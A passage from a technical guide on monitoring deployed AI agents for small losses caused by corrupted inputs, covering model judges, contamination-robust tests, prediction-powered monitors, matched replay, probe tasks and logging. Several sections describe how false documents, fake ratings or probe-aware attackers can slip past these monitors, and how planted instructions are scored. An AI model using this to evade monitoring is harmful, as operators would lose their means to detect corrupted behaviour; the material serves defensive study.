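With 90% for both, J is 0.8. The judged success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 10% = 82% normally and 81.2% with the one-point loss, so the visible loss is 0.8 points. The variance also grows, from 0.09 to 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148, because the judged rate is closer to 50%. The formula for a fixed test then gives

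2.487² × 0.148/0.008² ≈ 14,300 tasks.

With the separate variances for the normal and lowered rates, the figure is about 14,400, or 2.5 times the 5,730 needed with true outcomes.

The same calculation works for any yes-or-no substitute, including complaints. The last row of the table assumes customers complain about 20% of failures and 1% of successes. The two rows with 97% and 87% use error rates from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where an automatic classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of review comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones.

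| Source of the outcome | Successes marked as successes | Failures marked as failures | J | Tasks needed for a one-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5,730 |
| Judge | 97% | 87% | 0.84 | 9,200 |
| Judge | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 9,400 |
| Judge | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 14,400 |
| Judge | 87% | 97% | 0.84 | 14,900 |
| Judge | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 33,200 |
| Complaints | 99% | 20% | 0.19 | 49,300 |

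Swapping the 97% and 87% rates leaves J unchanged but raises the number of tasks needed by more than half. Nine in ten tasks really succeed, so a judge that rejects good work records many false failures, which make the real ones harder to detect. For an agent that usually succeeds, a judge that rarely rejects good work is therefore better, even if it misses a few more failures.

A fast model judge that makes some errors can still be more useful than true outcomes that arrive late. If the judge has 90% sensitivity and specificity, a CUSUM on its judgments detects the one-point loss after about 16,000 tasks, or 16 days, compared with 38 days for a CUSUM on true outcomes that arrive after a 30-day wait.

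To convert a judged rate into a true one, the operator solves the equation for p:

p = (judged success rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A judged rate of 81.2% is corrected to 0.712/0.8, or 89%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from tasks that people have also labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates and notes that it assumes the judge is better than random guessing. The correction doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed, because dividing by J enlarges the chance variation and the loss by the same factor.

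Staff also have to label tasks to measure the judge's errors. If they label 200 tasks, about 20 will be failures, and the corrected success rate will have a standard error of about 2.7 points from this source alone, which is far too large to measure a one-point loss directly. But an operator who uses the same judge for the reference and current tasks needs only the difference between the two judged success rates, divided by J. The same 200 labels give J to within about 9%, which is accurate enough.

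### When the judge's error rates change

All of this depends on the judge's error rates staying stable. If an update lowers the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 89%, the judged success rate falls by 0.9 points, slightly more than if the agent's true success rate had fallen by one point. The operator should keep the judge's model and instructions fixed, and run the old and new judges on the same tasks before switching.

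The same judge's error rates can also change when the agent's answers change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judge models grade two other models' answers to mathematics and biology questions. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. If a judge erred equally often on right and wrong answers, the running example would need about 4.4 times as many tasks as with true outcomes at a J of 0.67, and more than 300 times as many at a J of 0.09.

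In biology, both judges were much better at grading Qwen 2.5 7B than Gemma 3 12B. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. When Fiedler used separate human labels for each model to adjust an estimate based mainly on true labels, Gemma came out ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead.

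The form of an answer can affect its score even when the scoring program isn't a language model. Tao and Yin compared their scorer with human judges on 20 tasks. The scorer and the judges both gave a success rate of 1.00 for agents that had simply run the task twice. For agents that had been told to verify their first answer, the scorer gave 0.80 and the judges gave 1.00. An operator who relied on such a scorer could measure a false 20-point loss after changing the agent's instructions.

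### A judge that reads the same false source

Corrupted inputs may also mislead the judge. Suppose a false document gives the wrong price for a product. The agent quotes that price, and the judge checks it against the same document and marks the answer correct. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) notes that models tend to accept wrong tool results when no error message accompanies them.

The visible loss then depends on how often the judge catches the additional failures, which may be much less often than it catches ordinary ones. If it normally has 90% sensitivity and specificity but catches only half of the failures caused by the false document, the visible loss shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 points, and detecting it takes about 57,000 tasks instead of 14,400. If the judge accepts the false answers as often as it accepts correct ones, the judged success rate doesn't change. Labels from a healthy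 period can't be used to detect this problem, because the only failures they include are ordinary ones.

In Tao and Yin's experiment on public tables, retries succeeded only with clean evidence. When the agent reviewed an earlier attempt, 47 of 48 reviews ended in the right answer with clean new evidence, and none did with false evidence. A separate judge with access only to the same false evidence would have no better basis for finding the error.

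A judge therefore isn't independent just because it is a different model. More generally, Solozobov points out that monitoring systems that compare several models can't detect a change that affects all of them in the same way. The judge needs evidence that arrives by another route, such as the original sales records instead of a summary, the supplier's invoice instead of a web page, or the result of running the code instead of its description. Tao and Yin warn that two routes may still share a source or the software behind it, so it helps to trace where each piece of evidence comes from.

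Independent evidence takes more resources to gather, so an operator may have it only for a sample. If the ordinary judge passes a much larger share of the sampled failures than it used to, that is a warning even if the judged success rate looks normal.

### When somebody manipulates the feedback

An attacker who can plant a false document may also be able to influence the feedback. A seller could use false product data to win orders from a purchasing agent and then post good ratings from fake accounts. A competitor could report good work as faulty, so that the operator removes a reliable source. Solozobov warns that attackers may aim at whatever automatic signal is used in place of the true outcome.

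An attacker can hide a small loss by changing very few reported outcomes. In the running example, reporting ten failures a day as successes hides the one-point loss completely. More data doesn't help, because the reported failure rate stays at 10% for as long as the manipulation continues.

A *contamination-robust test* stays valid as long as an attacker alters no more than a stated share ε of the outcomes. A healthy agent's reported failure rate could then be as high as 10% + ε, and the rate of an agent with the one-point loss could be as low as 11% − ε. A true loss of δ therefore leaves a gap of only δ − 2ε for the test to detect.

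If ε is 0.2%, the two rates are 10.2% and 10.8%, and a fixed test needs about 16,000 tasks instead of 5,730. If ε is 0.5%, both rates are 10.5%, and no test based on these reports alone can detect the loss. When outcomes are amounts of money, the test must also cap how much a single record can add to the evidence, or one invented refund could outweigh hundreds of real orders.

The guarantee depends on the assumed ε, which the operator can't verify from the reports. Counting at most one report per customer makes fake accounts less useful. Staff can provide a stronger defence by checking a random sample of tasks, chosen after the agent has finished. An attacker who can't influence that choice or the checks can't alter the results.

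### Many machine labels and a few true ones

A judge is quicker than such a sample alone, but it may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. In the running example, its estimate would work as follows.

1. Staff check a random sample of tasks and find the true failure rate in it, F.
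2. The judge marks the same checked tasks without seeing the staff's results, and finds a failure rate of m.
3. The judge also marks the unchecked tasks, and finds a failure rate of M.
4. The operator calculates

estimated failure rate = F + η × (M − m),

where η is a weight that says how far to rely on the judge.

Suppose staff find failures in 10% of a sample, while the judge marks 18% of the same sample and 19% of the unchecked tasks as failures. The judge overstates failures, but the difference between its two rates suggests that the sample had a slightly lower failure rate than the unchecked tasks. The estimated failure rate is 11% with η = 1 and 10.5% with η = 0.5.

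Because the sample is random, M and m are equal on average, however bad the judge is. The correction therefore averages zero, so a bad judge can make the estimate noisier but can't bias it. The weight has to be set from earlier data, because choosing it after seeing the current results could bias the estimate.

The best weight depends on J and falls towards zero as the judge gets closer to guessing. In the running example, a formula in Fiedler's paper gives a weight of about 0.49 for a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity. At that weight, the judge reduces the number of checked tasks needed from 5,730 to about 3,600, or from 115 days to 72 at 50 checked tasks a day. With η = 1, the operator would need about 6,500 checked tasks, more than without a judge. An unlimited number of machine labels from this judge would reduce the number of checks by no more than 39%.

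Relying on the judge alone would take only about 14 days, so protecting against its mistakes adds almost two months here. An operator can reasonably run both monitors and treat an alarm from the judge alone as a reason to check more tasks.

Zhang and colleagues turn the estimate into a monitor by calculating a lower limit on the average failure rate since monitoring began and an upper limit on the normal failure rate. The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, so it holds at all times. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two limits' error probabilities. That sum was 25% in most of the experiments, much looser than the 5% used for the running example.

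Each step in the experiments supplied one true label and 15 machine labels. In a test on images with gradually increasing noise, the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

Another test used a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to answer questions that became harder from step 200. Its average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for true labels alone. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms. With adaptive weights, the average alarm came at step 509 using labels from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and at step 450 using labels from GPT-4.1. Adapting the weight instead of fixing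 it at 1 made the alarm 11 to 21 steps earlier, depending on the labelling model.

These gains are modest, in line with the calculation for the running example, partly because giving the judge more weight widens the range of values the estimate can take, which makes the lower limit more conservative. Zhang and colleagues show that the method is faster only if the judge reduces the variance enough to offset this.

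The drops in these tests were also large. With one true label per step, the monitor had used about 500 checked answers when it raised the alarm at step 500, far too few to detect a one-point loss. It tracks the average since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to a loss that starts late. In the question-answering test, 80 steps passed before the average crossed the tolerated level. An operator who expects a loss to begin at an unknown time would do better to use the corrected estimates in a change-detection method.

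The true labels also have to arrive soon. If staff wait a month for refunds to show the true outcome, the correction is a month out of date, and a judge that has begun to accept false answers will go unnoticed for that month. Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which true labels arrive only every few steps. It still beat the monitor that used only true labels, but between labels it relies on an assumption about the substitute signal's errors, and corrupted inputs could break that assumption.

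### When indirect signals are enough

Solozobov tested whether an operator can manage without true outcomes until they arrive, using 590,540 online card transactions over 182 days. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then tracked three signals that need no true outcomes: the distributions of the model's scores and of the incoming data, and the model's uncertainty. He altered the data in the next five 30-day periods in known ways and compared the combined signal with its value for the unaltered data.

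| What changed | Periods in which the combined signal changed |
|---|---|
| Incoming data only | 5 of 5 |
| Incoming data and true outcomes | 5 of 5 |
| True outcomes only | 0 of 5 |

Solozobov changed only the outcomes, by relabelling more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate. By the last period, the labelled fraud rate had fallen to 0.2% and the model could barely predict the new labels. The combined signal was exactly the same as for the unaltered data, because none of its three parts uses the labels.

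The successes are less impressive than they look. Solozobov counted a change as detected when the signal differed from its value for the unaltered version of the same period, but someone running a live system has no unaltered version to compare with. The signal also fell from 0.75 to 0.29 when he changed nothing, largely because its formula lowers the score as the latest true outcomes get older. He tested only one dataset, a deliberately simple model and three of the seven kinds of signal he describes. The untested kinds include complaints and comparisons between models.

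The failure is the more useful result because it follows from what the signals measure and doesn't depend on the dataset. Corrupted inputs often produce the same situation, in which customers' requests and the agent's confidence stay the same but more of its answers are wrong. Indirect signals can reveal the problem only if it changes something they record. Many planted pages might do that, but one altered price in a familiar document probably won't.

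Solozobov concludes that organisations need to check true outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap they can tolerate. The number of checks matters as much as the interval. Checking 50 outcomes a day gives 1,500 in a month, which is just enough to detect a two-point loss with 80% power. Detecting a one-point loss with the same power takes about four times as many.

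## Getting more evidence from each task

Operators who can't collect more outcomes can often learn more from the ones they have. The overall success rate uses only whether each task succeeded. Also accounting for what the agent read, or how the same task goes with clean inputs, can reduce the number of tasks needed to detect a loss by a factor of ten or more.

### Comparing outcomes by source

In the earlier LangGraph example, where 2% of tasks are exposed and their success rate falls from 90% to 58%, the operator needs about 14,000 tasks to detect the loss from the overall average. Suppose the operator suspects one document and looks only at the tasks that read it. There are now too few tasks to use the normal distribution, so the operator uses an exact binomial test, which is based on the exact probability of each possible number of failures.

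Twelve exposed tasks are enough to detect the loss. If the operator raises the alarm at four or more failures among them, a healthy agent triggers it 2.6% of the time and an agent with the loss triggers it 81% of the time. One task in 50 reads the document, so collecting 12 exposed tasks takes about 600 tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, that is 14 hours instead of two weeks.

Usually the operator doesn't suspect a particular source and has to watch them all. With 200 healthy sources and a 2.6% chance of a false alarm at each, about five would raise false alarms. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, here from 5% to 0.025%. The exact test then needs 28 tasks per source and raises the alarm at ten failures. That takes about 1,400 tasks in all, still a tenth of the number needed when testing the overall average. By then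 the document has caused about nine extra failures instead of 89.

The correction therefore multiplies the number of tasks by 2.3 in this example. For smaller drops, where the normal formula applies, the factor is 3.0, because the z value for false alarms rises from 1.645 to 3.48. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a factor of 2.11 for 40 two-sided comparisons. The factor rises slowly as more sources are added, and 2,000 sources would need about 3.9 times as many tasks per source as a single source.

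Each source needs its own baseline failure rate. Customers may use one database mainly for hard requests, so tasks that read it normally fail 20% of the time. If the operator compares that database with the general rate of 10%, the chance of a false alarm is 4% in every 28 tasks, about 160 times the intended rate. Some agents also use a particular source only after others haven't helped, which makes a harmless source look bad. When the expected drop is large, a modest history is enough to correct for this. After 600 earlier tasks, the standard error of a source's normal failure rate is about 1.2 percentage points.

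An agent may also retrieve a document without using it, as when a search returns ten passages and the agent uses one. Suppose a false document affects only a quarter of the tasks that retrieve it. Success among all those tasks then falls by 8 points instead of 32, and with 200 sources the operator needs about 300 such tasks to detect the fall. Identifying the tasks that used the document would reduce that number to 112, of which 28 are affected. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes methods, such as ContextCite, that estimate which parts of an agent's input support a given statement. These methods could identify those tasks but would need extra computing.

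If the log doesn't record the source, the operator needs the full 14,000 tasks. Even a rough label reduces that number. Suppose the log shows only whether the agent used web search, which it did in 40% of tasks. If all the exposed tasks are in that group, the group's success rate falls by 1.6 points, and the operator can detect the drop after about 5,700 tasks in all. The number needed shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the group, as long as the group contains every exposed task.

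Spreading the corruption over many sources gives an attacker only limited protection from detection if each source is wholly false. Suppose 20 false documents are spread evenly across the exposed 2% of tasks. By the time the overall average would reveal the loss, the agent will have read each document in only 14 tasks. The corrected test would by then have a 36% chance of detecting each one, so it would find about seven of the 20.

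Corruption is much harder to find by comparing sources when it is spread thinly across all of them. Suppose each task reads one of 200 equally popular websites, and 2% of visits to every site return a false page. Each site's success rate then falls by only 0.64 percentage points. Detecting that loss site by site takes 14,000 tasks per site, or 2.8 million in all, even before correcting for 200 tests. An operator who tracks the overall average can detect the same loss after 14,000 tasks in total, so operators who compare sources should also keep monitoring the overall average.

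### Matched replay

*Matched replay* needs no suspect source. It works as follows.

1. The operator saves a clean copy of the pages, documents, tables and stored memory that the agent may read.
2. After a live task, the same agent runs the same request again with the clean copy. It makes no real purchases and sends no real messages.
3. The operator scores both results and counts the pairs in which only one run succeeded.

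A hard request is hard in both runs, so its difficulty cancels out. Pairs in which both runs succeed or both fail contain no evidence about which inputs are worse. If d is the share of pairs that disagree and δ is the loss size, the number of pairs needed is approximately

n = (z for false alarms + z for power)² × d/δ².

Suppose only the live run fails in 1.5% of pairs and only the clean run fails in 0.5%, so the runs disagree on 2% of tasks and the net loss is one percentage point. The operator needs 6.18 × 0.02/0.01², or about 1,240 pairs, compared with 5,730 tasks for the ordinary test. The runs disagree in about 25 of those pairs, and the live run does worse in about 19 of the 25. If the inputs made no difference, the live run would do worse in 18 or more of 25 only about 2% of the time.

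The result depends heavily on the 2%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes a video question-answering test in which two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, with 18 favoring one method and 17 the other. At that rate of disagreement, 200 questions can reliably reveal only a difference of at least 8.3 percentage points.

An agent's results also vary when nothing in the set-up changes. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 coding tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, running each set-up ten times. The success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of attempts at the same task, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces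 of words), then searched one file in the first attempt and a whole directory in the second. Only the second attempt solved the task.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks and not from repeated runs of the same task. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which asks questions that require several documents. With success rate p, two identical runs disagree on a share of tasks equal to

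2 × p(1 − p) × (1 − intraclass correlation).

The table applies these values to an agent with 90% success, but they come from agents with other success rates, so they are only a rough guide.

| Pairs that disagree | Pairs needed for a one-point loss | Possible origin of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,240 | The example above |
| 4% | 2,500 | Most consistent GAIA result in Mustahsan and colleagues |
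| 9% | 5,600 | Least consistent FRAMES result |
| 12.5% | 7,700 | Least consistent GAIA result |
| 18.8% | 11,600 | Live and clean results unrelated to each other |

When the two runs are independent, they disagree on 18% of tasks if there is no loss and 18.8% if there is one. Pairing then gives no advantage, since the 11,600 pairs in the last row match the number that two separate samples would need. Matched replay beats a test against a known reference only if the runs disagree on less than about 9% of tasks.

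Some agents may be near that limit even under strict control. In *ContractBench* (2026), a simulated clock, fixed random numbers and a temperature of zero removed most sources of variation. Three runs gave identical results in 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task, and the rest were concentrated in tasks that depend on timing. At that rate, two runs would disagree about 9% of the time. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons between pairs of different models, pairing had a similarly moderate benefit, reducing the number of questions by a median factor of 2.15.

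An operator can avoid much of this noise by replaying only the tasks whose inputs have changed since the clean copy. If an agent read exactly what the copy contains, later corruption can't have affected that task. Suppose the agent reads something that has changed in 10% of tasks, and those tasks account for the entire one-point loss. Their success rate falls by ten points, from 90% to 80%. Even if results vary completely at random between runs, about 160 pairs are enough, which the agent produces in about 1,600 tasks. This works well for company documents, which change rarely, but less well for web pages, where a new advertisement or date counts as a change unless the comparison covers only the passages the agent used.

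Scoring can add noise too. Customers never see the replayed result, so the operator has to judge it without their feedback. A model judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity that marks the two results independently would give them different marks in 18% of pairs where both are equally good. Comparing the results first and judging only those that differ avoids most of this noise. The comparison should cover the decision or the figure, because the wording nearly always differs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that fewer than 5% of final answers matched exactly across repeated runs.

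The replay itself may also change the result, for instance if a website responds faster in the evening. Canale and Soulis (2026) address this in *ReplayRCA*, which presents a benchmark for diagnosing failed agent runs. Before testing a repair, they restore the exact earlier state and check that the simulated environment reproduces every recorded observation. They also replay the agent's original action as a placebo, so that they don't credit a diagnosis with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Of 143 candidate runs, 103 gave results stable enough to use after a restart. An operator can do the same by replaying both the saved live inputs and the clean copy, which takes two extra runs per task.

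Pairing doesn't remove the problem of tasks that fail together, since one false document may affect a whole group of similar requests. In Kotawala's data, 432 questions seemed enough to detect a 6.6-point gap between two models, but correcting for the gap's concentration in certain subjects raised the figure to 13,621. Kotawala also warns that three common power calculations give half the correct number of pairs if the user simply multiplies their result for one group by one minus the correlation.

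### Why the clean copy has to be older than the corruption

If the saved copy already contains the false document, both runs read it and tend to fail. The expected difference between them is then zero, however many pairs the operator collects. A copy that the operator refreshes every month has the same fault as a rolling reference, since a document planted in March will be in April's copy.

An old copy has the opposite problem. A price that was right in January may be wrong in June, and a clean run that uses it then counts as a failure. If the right answer has changed for 1% of tasks, the clean success rate falls by about 0.9 points, enough to hide most of a one-point loss.

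An operator who keeps several dated copies of the agent's inputs can replay a task on the oldest copy whose relevant facts are still correct, and add a new version of a document only after someone has checked it against an independent record. Stored memory needs the same care because it changes with every task and may contain notes based on a document that staff have since removed. An operator with no copy from before the corruption can't fix the comparison by collecting more pairs, and has to reconstruct clean inputs from original records or suppliers.

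### Probe tasks with known answers

A *probe task* is a task with a known right answer that the operator runs regularly to check the agent. The operator gets the result at once, without waiting for a customer. MarginLab's daily coding tests are probe tasks. Because the set of probe tasks stays the same, the operator can't mistake a change in customers' requests for a loss in the agent's results.

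General probe sets are expensive when the loss is small. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on their 500-task benchmark, each of the two agent versions being compared must complete every task about nine times to reveal a two-point difference, and 36 times to reveal a one-point difference. The calculation assumes their median variation between runs, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. Thirty-six rounds are 18,000 runs per version, which would cost $540 at the three cents per run in Bhardwaj's evaluation, or $36,000 to $54,000 at the $2 to $3 per run that MarginLab's developer estimated.

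Probes aimed at particular sources need far fewer runs. Suppose an operator writes one easy question for each of 200 sources, and the healthy agent answers such questions correctly 99% of the time. If a false document lowers that to 67% for one source, running its question 12 times and raising the alarm at three failures detects the drop with 81% probability, even after correcting for testing 200 sources. Testing all 200 takes 2,400 runs, which cost $72 at three cents each and $4,800 to $7,200 at $2 to $3 each.

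Probing takes 12 runs, fewer than the 28 live tasks calculated above, because an agent that almost never fails a probe produces few false leads. But with one probe per source per day, those runs take 12 days, whereas a popular source with 20 customers a day supplies its 28 tasks in a day and a half. Probes are therefore most useful for important sources that customers rarely use.

The arithmetic assumes that a false document makes the probe fail some of the time. But a probe may test a delivery date when the false passage concerns a price, and the agent will then pass however many times the probe is run. Repetition also can't reveal a false document that no probe covers. If the agent uses 2,000 documents and the probes cover 200 of them, a single false document chosen at random has a 90% chance of not being covered.

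Adding questions is better than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when results vary much more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. More probe questions also cover more sources. The operator can draw new questions from recent customer requests, have staff check each answer against original records, and retire questions whose answers have changed.

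To resemble real work, probes should use the same tools, search system and stored memory as customers' tasks, because a test with an empty memory can't reveal a false note in the real one. The probes shouldn't add notes to the stored memory. An attacker who can recognise the probes could corrupt only the other tasks, so a fixed public set offers little protection against a deliberate attack.

### Checks within a task

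An agent's early mistake often affects the later steps of a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on artificial tasks of different lengths. The first error in long tasks tended to come about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered from it. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third.

The effect was strongest in a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each step. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. Mittal concludes from how the runs failed that checking single steps would probably catch failures earlier and at lower cost than waiting for the final result, but did not test such checks. The tasks were synthetic, the models included older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude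 3 Haiku, and the published success rates for the chain task are consistent with about 15 runs per model at each chain length. The agents also made the errors themselves, though a false input accepted early could persist in the same way.

Counting wrong steps instead of failed tasks adds little evidence by itself. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any wrong step makes it fail. If the success rate drops from 90% to 89%, the error rate per step rises from 0.53% to 0.58%. Counting steps gives the operator 20 times as many observations, but still only about one error per failed task, so detecting the drop takes about as many tasks as it would by counting failed tasks.

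A check helps when healthy tasks almost never fail it. Suppose a program compares every price the agent uses with the supplier's invoice and normally finds a mismatch in 0.2% of tasks. If corrupted prices cause the whole one-point loss, mismatches rise to 1.2%. Detecting that rise takes about 360 tasks, one-sixteenth of the usual 5,730, because the hundred or so ordinary failures a day no longer hide the new ones. If the check catches only half of the affected tasks, detection takes about 960 tasks.

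Like a model judge, such a check needs evidence from a separate source, and the operator has to know what to check. A price comparison won't reveal a false delivery date, but the final outcome reflects harm from either a bad price or a false date.

Some checks don't require knowing the right answer. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks and found that 60% of the differences in tool use between repeated runs began in the first two steps. A monitor could therefore compare an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run. Models were correct 90.2% of the time where they chose tools in a consistent order and 61.2% of the time elsewhere, though part of that gap may be due to easier tasks.

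This method is suited to detecting corruption that diverts the agent to a different tool. It is unlikely to detect a false figure, because the agent can call the right tools in the right order and still receive a wrong number. Differences in tool inputs, such as the wording of a search, did not predict whether the agent succeeded.

*AgentSentry* (2026) applies matched replay to a single step. It reruns the step without real effects, once on the original tool result and once on a cleaned version, and compares the actions the agent proposes. If the agent proposes sending money only when it reads the original, the content probably caused that. The method defends against planted instructions. A false price contains no instruction to remove, so the cleaning could leave it in place, and the two actions would then match.

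A monitor could also add up weak warnings. Many security tools score each input for how much it resembles a planted instruction, and raise an alarm only when a single score is high. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested whether a CUSUM over these scores could detect attacks spread over several inputs that each scored below the alarm level.

When nine attacks that were not spread out were compared with 40 harmless runs, the CUSUM ranked the attack above the harmless run in 86% of pairs. Scoring inputs one at a time ranked the harmful input above the harmless one in 77% of pairs. Taking the highest single score in each run did about as well as the CUSUM, at 83%, so this part of the study gives little reason to add up scores.

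The evidence on spread-out attacks is very limited. In code-repository tasks, Corll compared how much the added text raised the CUSUM in four attack cases and six harmless controls. The increase was larger for the attack in 17 of 24 pairings, compared with 12 expected by chance. The CUSUM rose more in two of the harmless controls than in two of the attacks. In a broader set of actions, it didn't rise in any of the three attack cases, because the detector scored harmful and harmless text alike.

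The four repository cases came from only three tasks, and Corll warns that running more models on those tasks would not add independent evidence. Even if all three attack tasks had scored above all six harmless controls, chance alone would produce that result 1 time in 84, and the actual separation was far from perfect.

Corll concludes that accumulation can amplify a weak signal but can't create one. Evidence builds up faster when the scores rise more. If corrupted inputs raise the average score by half a standard deviation, and the scores are independent and normally distributed, each input adds 0.125 on average to the logarithm of the evidence, so about 24 of them reach the e-process limit of ln 20. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 600, and with no rise the evidence never accumulates. A detector of planted instructions can't distinguish an outdated price or a mislabelled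 column from ordinary text, so a CUSUM on outcomes is more useful to an operator worried about such errors.

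## What to log, how much and for how long

An operator can compare outcomes by source, or replay a task on clean inputs, only if the agent's software recorded the necessary facts at the time. A small loss takes weeks to detect, so the operator has to decide what to record before anyone suspects a problem. Keeping everything forever takes a lot of space and conflicts with privacy law. It is also unnecessary, because most of the tests need very little data about each task.

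The practical approach is for the operator to keep an *outcome record* for every task and a *trace* for only a sample of tasks. An outcome record is a short log entry with the task's result, version numbers and sources. A trace is the full log of everything the agent read, wrote and did in a task.

WikiTrace, an agent memory system described in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), divides its logs in a similar way. For each run, it stores a log of every turn and a separate short file with the task type, instruction, result and number of steps. The short files are enough to calculate a success rate for each type of task. But one example, from a simulated household task, lists no model version or sources, so an operator couldn't use it to find a corrupted document.

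### The fields of an outcome record

| Field | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Task number, start time, code for the customer | Count tasks per day, correct for tasks that fail together, accept only one report per customer |
| Result (success, failure or an amount of money) | Calculate the average outcome and run the tests |
| Origin of the result (customer, staff or a model judge, with the judge's version) | Keep true outcomes apart from judged ones and correct for the judge's errors |
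| Date the result became known | Compare tasks at the same age and tell a success from a task whose result is still missing |
| Task type | Tell a loss from a change in the mix of requests |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Decide when a new reference is justified |
| Identifier and content hash of every source read, including stored memory | Compare outcomes by source and find every exposed task |

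A *content hash* is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. The operator needs it because a source can change while its address stays the same. If somebody altered a supplier's price list on 3 March, the operator can use the hash to separate the tasks that read the old list from those that read the new one. After the repair, the operator can also use it to find customers who may need a corrected answer. In the earlier example with 2% of tasks exposed, about 280 tasks read the false document in two weeks.

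For web pages, the software should hash only the passages it gave to the agent, since other parts of a page change often. For stored memory, the record should also name the task that produced each note, so the operator can trace newer notes back to a false one.

The log should record the name of the specific model version that answered, because an operator may request a model by a general name and the provider can change the version behind it without notice. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) is just as easy to lose. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the conversations behind 194 model calls from the data that six agent frameworks had saved, and every message matched. But they could recover the system prompt from the saved data of only two frameworks. Three others kept it in the program's configuration, and the sixth set-up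 had none.

The software should create the record when the task starts and add the result later. If it writes a record only at the end, a task that crashes leaves none. If 20 of the running example's 100 daily failures are crashes, the log contains 900 successes in 980 tasks, a success rate of 91.8% instead of 90%. A new fault that makes more tasks crash would go unnoticed.

### How much space the logs take

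At 1 KB per outcome record, 1,000 tasks a day produce 1 MB a day, or about 0.4 GB a year. One kilobyte has room for the basic fields and about five sources, if each source's identifier and hash take 130 bytes in total. An agent that reads 50 sources per task needs about 7 KB per record, or 2.5 GB a year at the same task rate, which is very little storage.

Traces are much larger, taking about 180 GB a year at 0.5 MB each. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. At roughly four characters per token, 100,000 tokens of English text take up 0.4 MB, so 0.5 MB is a sensible first guess.

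Yu and colleagues measured the actual sizes of agent traces. They collected the published traces of 108 systems that had taken the SWE-bench Verified coding test, ran eight agent frameworks on their own tasks, and examined an agent that a company uses to prepare supply-chain quotes. The last column shows what the measured sizes add up to at 1,000 tasks a day.

| Basis | Size per task | Size per year |
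|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.5 MB | 180 GB |
| Coding test, system with the smallest traces | 6.6 KB | 2.4 GB |
| Coding test, middle half of the systems that solved 65–75% of tasks | 139–402 KB | 51–147 GB |
| Coding test, system with the largest traces | 10.6 MB | 3.9 TB |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, questions about documents | 0.33 MB | 120 GB |
| LangGraph, same questions | 5.1 MB | 1.9 TB |
| LangGraph, after removing repeated content | 0.50 MB | 180 GB |
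| Working quote agent, average of eight tasks | 55 MB | 20 TB |

The first guess is somewhat high for a typical coding agent and far too low for the quote agent. The quote agent's median task took up 715 KB, but its largest tasks were over a hundred times as big. One took up 131 MB, of which the finished work was 2.6 MB. Eight tasks are too few for a reliable average, but they show that a few huge tasks can take up most of the space, so an operator should measure the average size rather than rely on a typical task.

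Much of a log is repeated data. Some frameworks save the whole conversation again after every step, so the log grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In one test, an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times, for a total of 0.4 MB, but LangGraph's log reached 323 MB.

Yu and colleagues removed the repetition by storing each block of content once, under its hash, and replacing every copy with a reference. This made the logs 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and all 310 restored files passed the checks. The method suits an operator who already puts hashes in the outcome records. If the store keeps one copy of each version of every source, staff can look up what the agent read in a task even after deleting the task's trace, and they can use the dated copies for matched replay.

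### Keeping every record and a sample of the traces
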